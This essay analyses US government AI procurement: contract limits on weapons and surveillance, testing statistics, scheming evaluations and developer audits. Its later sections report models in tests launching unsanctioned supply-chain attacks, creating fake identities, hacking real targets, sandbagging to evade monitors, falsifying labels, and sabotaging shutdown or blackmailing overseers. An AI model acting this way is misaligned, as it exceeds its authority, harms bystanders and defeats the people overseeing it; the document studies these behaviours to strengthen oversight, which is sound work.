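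The General Services Administration (GSA) has been writing standard terms for its own AI contracts. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies," but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

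Oddly, that exception would have let the supplier keep a refusal that comes from training, because removing it means changing the weights, but not a filter that blocks the same request, because the supplier can remove that without changing them. The draft clause would also have taken precedence over the supplier's commercial terms, which usually include the usage policy.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that, after strong objections from industry, GSA narrowed the license in June to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Under that version, an agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims could not assume it could also use the model to scan social media. GSA issued the clause on September 28. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the issued text and does not mention a return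 to the wider license. It reports that the government can suspend a model at any time and that a supplier must give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens safety guardrails.

The final clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so a usage policy that conflicts with it has no force. A supplier that wants to keep a limit has to get it into the contract. The clause's history also suggests that suppliers do better when they object together. Anthropic refused an all-lawful-uses clause alone and lost its place on the department's networks, whereas GSA withdrew a similar license after a whole industry complained. The stakes were lower for GSA, though, since it buys mostly for civilian offices.

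### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. That version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and the department must test hardware and software under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from that review, such as guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need.

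The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target before launch may already have exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment. The directive applies less clearly to software outside the weapon, such as a language model that ranks 200 possible targets for an officer who then has one minute for each. OpenAI's limit applies only where a rule "requires human control," and because the directive uses the word "judgment" instead, a department lawyer could argue that it never requires human control.

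A contractual ban would still bind the department after senior officials had approved a weapon, waived the review or rewritten the policy, because the department cannot remove the ban alone. It would also bring in the developer's evidence about how its model fails, which the directive's review process doesn't guarantee. But the ban would cover only that developer's model, so the department could use a rival's model in the same weapon.

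The department has a fair objection to a flat ban. Its reviewers consider one weapon at a time, using test results for that weapon, whereas a loosely worded ban may treat a gun that shoots down missiles like a drone that hunts people. When a missile is seconds away, people may die if someone has to approve each shot. Amodei also described some uses as beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do," which implies that the ban should lapse once the technology improves, but a flat ban includes no test for deciding when that has happened.

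### Domestic surveillance and the meaning of "lawful"

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before compelling a phone company to hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Agencies also buy location histories and other personal data from commercial brokers, and some have concluded that they need no warrant to buy data rather than compel its disclosure. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it read *Carpenter* this way. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

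An all-lawful-uses clause would therefore let an agency run a model over purchased data wherever its lawyers consider the purchase legal. The agency argues that a broker's other customers can buy the same records, so it would be strange to deny them to people looking for a foreign spy. Anthropic answers that AI changes what an agency can learn from the records. A list of a phone's locations means little until someone matches it to a home, a clinic and a church. A model can do this for millions of people, which once required more analysts than any agency had.

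A law can also have an official interpretation that the public doesn't know about. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2001, let the government obtain "any tangible things" relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret surveillance court accepted the government's argument that this covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, because some would prove relevant and nobody could tell in advance which. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the program in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

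In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The court called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted," but did not decide whether the program also violated the Constitution. Congress ended this form of bulk collection later that year.

More than a dozen judges had approved the program, so the officials who ran it were not simply ignoring the law. But this also means that in 2010 a supplier whose contract allowed all lawful uses would have had no ground for complaint, even if it had known what was happening. A clause restating the law would not have helped either, because the government believed it was complying with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A clause that specifically banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records would have applied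 whatever the secret court had decided, although the supplier would still have needed some way to learn of the breach.

Mass screening has another problem, even if every court approves it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agency screens 260 million adults for 1,000 real targets, using a model that detects 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

- Targets flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
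- Innocent people flagged: 259,999,000 × 0.001 = about 260,000
- Share of flagged people who are targets: 990 ÷ 260,989 = about 0.4 percent, or one in 264

If an analyst spent an hour on each flagged person, the agency would need about 130 analysts working full time for a year, and they would spend nearly all their time investigating innocent people. To flag no more innocent people than targets, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 263,000 innocent people. Few tests are large enough to show that a model is that accurate.

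The result depends mostly on how many people the agency screens. Suppose it started instead with 10,000 people who had been in contact with known suspects, 100 of them real targets. The same model would flag 99 targets and about 10 innocent people, and an analyst could check them all within three weeks. This supports a limit on screening whole populations, but not a ban on using AI to analyze any American's records. Anthropic's reliability argument is also stronger for surveillance than it first seems, because a model can be very accurate and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

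### Does a supplier's limit amount to a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed more specifically, in his memorandum of March 2, 2026, that Anthropic had asserted in the negotiations that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain."

Michael later explained what he meant in a court declaration of March 24. He said that at a meeting more than three months earlier, on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders "expressed that DoW would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its two limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the remark as an offer to permit exceptions. It found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of operational decisions beyond the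 usage policy itself.

Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. An offer to consider exceptions softens a prohibition, and Anthropic may well have meant it as a concession. But a commander would then have to call the company in the middle of an operation and, if nobody answered, either break the contract or stop. If Anthropic did propose exceptions by telephone, the government was right to object, even though the arrangement was more permissive than a flat ban.

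The objection is much weaker against a standing prohibition. A commander who knows months ahead that a model is unavailable for autonomous strikes can plan to use something else, just as she plans around the range of a missile. Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits during an operation, because refusing to sell the next version would affect the department's future plans but not a mission already under way. A limit inside the model or its safeguards is closer to a veto, because it takes effect at once, whatever the commander's reasons. OpenAI says the department accepted safeguards of this kind from it.

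Vague wording is a more serious problem. Suppose an officer wants a model to summarize 5,000 public posts after a bomb threat. If the contract forbids "mass surveillance" without defining it, he may feel he has to ask the supplier whether this use is allowed, which turns a standing prohibition into case-by-case approval. Better definitions would prevent most of these problems.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised it with a company that supplies the department with operational software. The record does not show whether the concern was about law, morality or the model's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. A commander might reasonably dislike the question, but asking it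 does not block the use. Rinehart agrees with the department that the state should decide what lawful military use is, but denies that it may punish a company for refusing the deal.

### A sample clause

The following terms are for a general-purpose model on a classified military network. They start with the all-lawful-uses clause and add a few limits that an inspector could check.

> 1. The Agency may use the Model for any lawful purpose within the scope of this contract, except as stated below. A use that depends on an unpublished legal opinion is not lawful for the purposes of this contract.

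The first sentence gives the department its general rule, so the terms don't need a long list of permitted uses. Under the second, which deals with the Section 215 problem, the agency could still act on a secret opinion but couldn't use this model to do so. Agencies will dislike this restriction because some legitimate intelligence work relies on classified opinions, and they might bargain for review by an inspector general instead.

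> 2. The Agency will not use the Model to select and attack people, or vehicles or buildings that may contain people, unless a person approves each attack. This limit no longer applies to a named weapon once senior officials have approved that weapon under Directive 3000.09 and testers accepted by both parties have reported that the Model meets the error limits in Annex A.

This wording does not restrict missile defense. It also makes the restriction depend on evidence, so the supplier cannot keep it out of habit and the department cannot end it by changing its own policy. The annex would have to set separate maximum error rates for each kind of target, because a low average error rate can hide a high rate of attacks on civilians.

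> 3. For intelligence or law enforcement purposes, the Agency will not use the Model to search, score or profile records about people in the United States, including purchased records, unless it has a specific, documented reason to investigate the person concerned or a direct contact of that person.

The terms require a documented suspicion before the search begins because of the screening arithmetic. They omit the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so an agency could not excuse a population-wide search by saying it was really looking for foreigners. They allow a search to include a suspect's direct contacts because investigators often have to start from one known suspect and work outward.

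> 4. The Supplier has no part in approving operations. In an emergency the head of the Agency may suspend paragraph 2 in writing for up to 30 days, and must inform the inspector general and the responsible committees of Congress within seven days.

Here an accountable official makes the exception, without having to call the company. An agency head could abuse this power, but only by signing a document that Congress would see. The surveillance limit has no emergency exception because the limit already allows searches that start from a known suspect.

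> 5. The Agency will keep an audit trail of every use that paragraphs 2 and 3 cover. The inspector general will review it each year and tell the Supplier whether a breach occurred, without disclosing operational details.

A supplier that can't see any use of its model needs someone else to check how it is used. This is technically modest. GSA's new clause already requires systems that work in several steps to provide an administrative audit trail with a summary of the steps they record, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which no supplier could reliably give.

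> 6. After a confirmed breach, the Agency will stop the use at once. The Supplier may withhold new versions and may end the contract on 12 months' notice, but it will not disable a version already in service.

The supplier gets a remedy that penalizes the agency without suddenly taking a working tool away from the commander. The notice period is long because the department needs many months to change suppliers, as the move away from Claude showed.

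## Testing a model before classified use

If a contract sets an error limit for a model, someone has to test whether the model meets it. The Defense Department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California briefly described their method in an August 2026 order. The testers check the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

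Keeping the developer out of the grading is sensible, because a company shouldn't grade its own product. But the description rests on Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, and it omits the number of prompts and the score a model needs. Prompts that imitate ordinary work mainly find ordinary errors. They would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, and Emil Michael's memorandum listed backdoors among the dangers. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that planting a backdoor through a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed. The department therefore has good reason to test any supplier's model for more than everyday competence.

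### Designing the test

Testers should first write down what the model is for and who is harmed when it is wrong. In the shipping example, analysts also read the original reports, so a dropped "not" usually wastes only a few minutes. If a navy used the model's summaries to choose which ships to board, armed sailors could board an innocent vessel because of the same mistake. The testers should also measure how often people make the mistake now. Tired analysts misread reports too, so an agency that requires a model to be perfect may keep a worse system.

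Test cases should come from the work the model will do, so for classified work some must be classified. Intercepted messages, for example, contain abbreviations, code words and bad translations that rarely appear in public documents. A commercial model is also unlikely to have seen classified material in training, so a good score is less likely to reflect memorization. If the agency sends failed cases to the supplier as feedback, the supplier may train the next version on them, so the agency should hold back some cases that the supplier never sees. The tests should also include hostile cases, such as a report with an instruction to the model planted in it, and some requests that the model should refuse.

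Staff should get the same version of the model that the testers examined, with the same tools and safeguards. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. Testers would have missed this attack if they had only put questions to the model.

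Testers also usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task, and AISI has shown that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. If an agency tests an agent under a lower cap than it uses in deployment, it has tested a weaker system than the one it will use.

Officials should set the pass mark before they see any results, because once a model has scored 94 percent, people who want to use it will easily find reasons why 94 is enough. Officials also need to agree on what counts as a success. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read a sample of what the model did as well as the total scores.

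The testers should finish by listing what they did not test. AISI set a good example in December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits AISI attached to this finding. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and some Windows protections were inactive. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

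For the shipping model, the list of untested inputs might include scanned documents, reports in Farsi and anything longer than 50 pages. The official who authorizes the system needs this list to know which uses nobody has checked.

### Models that conceal their aims

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and a model that did so deliberately could pass every step above. Pistillo and Stix consider this possibility in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, an October 2025 memorandum that draws on the work of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They call a model "scheming" if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while hiding those goals or its true abilities.

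Pistillo and Stix wrote for officials who had orders to produce new guidance but had not yet issued it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and CAISI to refine the department's responsible AI frameworks and to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Any later guidance from the department would have to fit Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first.

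Defense Department policy already requires AI to be reliable and governable. According to the official wording quoted by Pistillo and Stix, a reliable model will "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behavior. A model is governable if the agency can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

A scheming model would be unreliable because it would behave well only as long as doing so served its hidden goal. Pistillo and Stix imagine one that lies to its users, or that secretly passes classified data to the press or company staff without clearance. Such a model would also be ungovernable, because nobody would switch off a model that seemed to be working properly. In controlled simulations, some models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown or blackmail the people who appeared to be planning it.

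A model could work against its user even if it does what its developer wanted. A developer may train a model to protect privacy and avoid helping with severe harm, and then sell it to an agency that collects intelligence or designs weapons. This gives some support to officials who worry that a company's values are built into its model's weights, but it is a reason to test every supplier's model, including those from companies that accept all lawful uses.

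Pistillo and Stix recommend testing for at least eight kinds of behavior: disabling oversight, copying the model's own weights to an outside computer, underperforming on purpose, sabotage, secretly reporting users, gaming a measure of success, secretly gaining access to restricted tools, and lying. They compare this to a background check, which looks for bad signs and can't guarantee good character. Because a scheming model might still pass, they also want "control evaluations," in which experts assume the model is hostile and try to defeat the safeguards around it, such as monitors, limits on access and human approval for important actions. The results are useful only if the experts are at least as good at this as the model would be and the safeguards work as well in the field as in the test.

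Newer models are harder to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Because OpenAI gave the instruction, this is evidence of ability rather than motive. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. AISI also reported in November 2026 that the way testers select an attack policy can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

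Pistillo and Stix propose running both kinds of test in a controlled environment first, then repeating them under realistic conditions. The realistic tests would start with unclassified, low-stakes work, such as document automation, and move gradually to riskier jobs. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, the testers could record the situation, return the model to the controlled environment, and run thousands of simulations to see what it might have done next. This approach would also partly address the government's objection to delay, because staff could start using the model for routine work while testers were still examining it for more dangerous tasks.

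Agencies would write down acceptable failure rates before testing began, in the test and evaluation master plans the department already uses. A sample requirement in the memorandum allows no more than a set number of failures over so many thousand tests and specifies the experience, resources and model access testers must have. For some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so for now agencies could use the rates only to identify models that are clearly intolerable.

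The department often starts with a prototype agreement, which can lead to a production contract if the prototype meets agreed "success metrics." Pistillo and Stix's final recommendation is to include the failure rates in those metrics and refuse the production contract to any model that exceeds them. Agencies could do this without waiting for new guidance.

Most of this advice would be sound even if scheming is rare, but the case for urgency is weaker. Pistillo and Stix accept that scheming in current models may not pose an imminent danger, and much of their evidence comes from simulations in which researchers gave the model a misaligned goal. Apollo also has an interest in agencies adopting the kind of test it specializes in. An officer with a limited budget could reasonably spend most of it on testing for errors such as dropped negatives and misread coordinates, which are likely to do more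 damage this year than scheming. But some of the eight behaviors, such as gaming a score, don't require a hidden plan, and models already do them in tests.

### How many clean trials are enough

A failure rate in a contract or test plan means little unless the testers run enough trials to support it. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

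- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* trials. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 percent, so an office that processed 2,000 shipping reports a day could still get six bad summaries a day from a model with a perfect test record. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 trials in total.

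The table applies the rule to the shipping model, with invented limits.

| Error | Likely harm | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a "not" | The analyst loses time, or misreads the report if she skips the original | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Invents a port or a cargo | A patrol goes to the wrong place | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Follows an instruction planted in a report | Classified material leaks | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

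Human checking can reduce the amount of testing a model needs. If a model makes one error in 1,000 reports and an analyst catches nine in ten of those errors, one error in 10,000 reports goes uncaught. In testing, 3,000 trials without an error are enough to support the model's rate of one in 1,000. The agency also has to measure what share of errors the analyst catches, because people check less carefully after months of correct summaries.

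One person grading 30,000 summaries at five minutes each would need 2,500 hours. Software can grade them faster, but it will pass some bad answers. Long tasks are much harder to repeat. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $12.9 million and take 146 years of running time, although many could run at once. Agencies are unlikely to have direct evidence that an agent working for days without supervision fails seriously less than once in 10,000 tasks, so they have to limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

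The arithmetic also assumes the trials are independent and resemble the work in the field. If testers make 30,000 cases by rewording 300 reports, the test covers only 300 situations. If the work changes, the bound no longer applies. Suppose a war breaks out and 5 percent of incoming reports are of a kind the test did not include. If the model fails on 2 percent of those, those failures alone raise its overall failure rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the 30,000 trials supported.

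A change in the instructions can have the same effect. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports an Apollo test in which Astra labeled research data. When the instructions explained why inaccurate data would do harm, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015 percent. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Apollo did not regard the low rates it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often said it thought it was being tested.

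An enemy makes matters worse because he chooses the inputs and can keep trying. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an adversary who planted 1,000 documents containing such instructions would have about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. An agency should therefore set its pass mark for hostile inputs for a whole campaign of attacks, because a model with an excellent average per document can still be easy for a patient attacker to beat.

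### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how much a result can depend on test conditions. The institute tested the model before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. It published its findings on September 28, 2026, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other people will install.

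In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Within the simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

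The model often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A military system that sends automatic acknowledgments could create the same problem. An agent's request for authority should therefore go to a named person, and the software should block the action until that person answers.

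Clearer instructions greatly reduce attacks of this kind but do not eliminate them. In an earlier AISI test that Gooding describes, Astra pursued such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. Two failures in 500 are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3 percent, which is far too high for a system that could attack a bystander's network. In the September evaluation, Astra also occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI had rewritten the instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

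OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Gooding quotes the company's claim that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, compared with zero for Astra. Both results may be accurate. AISI's earlier test used difficult challenges on which previous attempts had failed, which may make a model more likely to look for a way around the task. A completed attack also requires skill, so a more capable model may score higher partly because it can finish attacks that a weaker one abandons. An agency relying on either test alone could have concluded that the wrong model was safer for its purposes.

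AISI considers the simulation the main weakness of its results, since Astra may have acted as it did because it noticed that nothing was real. That explanation is less reassuring because models had also acted against real targets two months earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions in July by which two models tried to compromise real people and organizations during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which seldom completed an attack in the September simulation, took the other two. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it.

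These results matter most for versions with reduced safeguards. A military cyber unit may need a model without the usual filters because they block its work, but those filters also block attacks that nobody ordered. The unit therefore can't rely on test results from the public version, and it needs other protections to replace the filters. AISI suggests that monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) may be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve. An agency that asks a supplier to loosen a filter after approval needs to retest the model.

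The 29.2 percent figure comes from one set of simulated tasks with one protection removed. It doesn't predict how often Astra would misbehave for an ordinary customer with the filters on, or for an analyst whose model can only read shipping reports. But it is a strong reason not to assume that a model will stay within its orders just because it is highly capable and its developer reports good behavior.

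### What government testers can add

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and AISI is part of the UK's science and technology ministry. Neither has to win a sale or run a military operation, so both have less reason to want a model to pass than its supplier or the agency that wants to use it. But they still answer to the governments that buy these systems.

Their other advantage is that they may have access to secret knowledge. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 50 technical questions about a weapon whose design is classified. A private tester who has only the open literature might judge 40 of the answers plausible and report a serious danger. A cleared weapons scientist might see that 38 of those 40 contain an error that would prevent the weapon from working. A private tester could also make the worse mistake of dismissing a strange answer that the scientist would recognize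 as correct.

In cyber testing, too, an intelligence agency may know of unpublished software flaws and of methods that hostile states are using now, while a private tester would have to guess what a foreign intelligence service can do. Government testers could build those flaws and methods into a simulated network and see whether a model exploits them or, in a defensive role, notices them.

Public sources show such cooperation but reveal little about what the secret tests contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI built its harder cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The center also helped review Zero Energy's security design. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models for more than a year in cyber, chemical,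 biological and other fields relevant to national security. A test that uses classified information will usually have a classified result, so the public may learn only that it took place.

The difference between state and private testers is partly a matter of choice, since an agency could give cleared staff at a private laboratory the same material. Some private testers have more experience with particular failures, as Apollo does with deception. Private testers are also freer to publish, although AISI publishes a good deal for a government body. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model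 generations.

Both institutes rely on companies for early access to closed models. OpenAI describes its agreements with them as voluntary, so a company could decline. The institutes don't need a company's cooperation to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 they jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found its cyber abilities behind those of leading closed US models.

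Outside evaluators have a harder time getting access to a model tuned for a classified network, because the agency has to invite them in. The Defense Department could send CAISI the exact version it plans to use, along with classified test cases that the supplier has never seen, and ask for a written result before the authorizing official decides. This would give the official a second opinion from people who are not trying to deploy the model. Finding out how the developer trained the model or kept its records would still require examining the company itself.

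## Auditing developers and agencies when the evidence is secret

An auditor can find out things that a test can't show, such as who had the chance to alter a model's weights, or whether the supplier ran its own tests several times and submitted only the best result. She compares records such as security logs and incident files with what the company told its customer. She can use the same methods at an agency to check whether officers used the model only for what the contract allows, and whether the version in service is the one that passed the tests.

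The Defense Department has its own reason to want audits, which is Emil Michael's fear of backdoors in models. Checking the records of who changed a model's training data is probably a better way to look for them than testing the model with many more prompts.

### What the auditing paper asks for

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues task the auditor with verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. A military buyer will care least about the social harms.

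The examination should cover the whole company, because a developer has many versions of its models in use at once. Some have different safeguards for particular customers, and some run in data centers that the customer controls. An auditor who studied only Anthropic's public product, for example, would miss Claude Gov.

At a minimum, the auditor must be able to ask the model a large number of questions. For more assurance, she may need the weights, a version with the safeguards off, records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports and meeting notes. To prevent leaks, she could read the most sensitive material on company premises, or work inside a secure computing environment that also stops the company from watching her tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried such an environment, but only with small systems outside normal production.

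Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Company statements, some internal documents, and tests of the model from outside | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
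| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, decision records, interviews and partial access to the model's internals | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas she did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
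| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but guesses that heavy investment might make them so during 2027. Audits at the two lower levels can catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. The Pentagon therefore cannot yet buy an audit that would settle Michael's worry about a hostile supplier deliberately hiding something.

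Brundage and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. The field has no accepted, detailed criteria for auditors to apply, so an audit could become box-ticking. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. A finding can go out of date within days if a developer changes a filter or connects a new tool. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and some contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from an audit requirement. The proposal may still be sound, but a purchasing agency should get its own cost estimate.

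### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, with reduced safeguards. No outsider could have examined that model by buying an OpenAI product.

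OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, and a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of access in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

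The return visits improved the work a good deal. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, the company provided a much larger set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that they now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was part of an agent's name.

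The outside investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good its own investigation was. An agency deciding whether to buy from OpenAI would want to know all three. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a thorough inquiry, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data.

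The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One of these agents summarized a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. The complaint is fair, although the voluntary arrangement did lead to some embarrassing facts being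 published within about six weeks of the attack. The work would probably rank near the bottom of the AAL scale because it was short and covered a single incident, even though few outsiders ever see records like these.

### What changes on a classified network

Brundage and colleagues wrote about companies that develop frontier models, not those that only deploy someone else's. An agency running Claude Gov is a deployer, so applying the assurance levels to it is an inference, not part of their proposal. They come closest to this case at AAL-4, where they expect that some auditors may need security clearances.

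The evidence is divided between the supplier and the agency. Anthropic has the training records for Claude Gov, while the department has the prompts, the logs and the list of uses. An audit of the company could therefore reach AAL-2 on how it trained the model but give no assurance about how the department uses it. Somebody has to be able to read both sets of records. The supplier's records may contain little classified material, unless the company tuned the model on classified data, so an agency could begin with those without waiting for security clearances.

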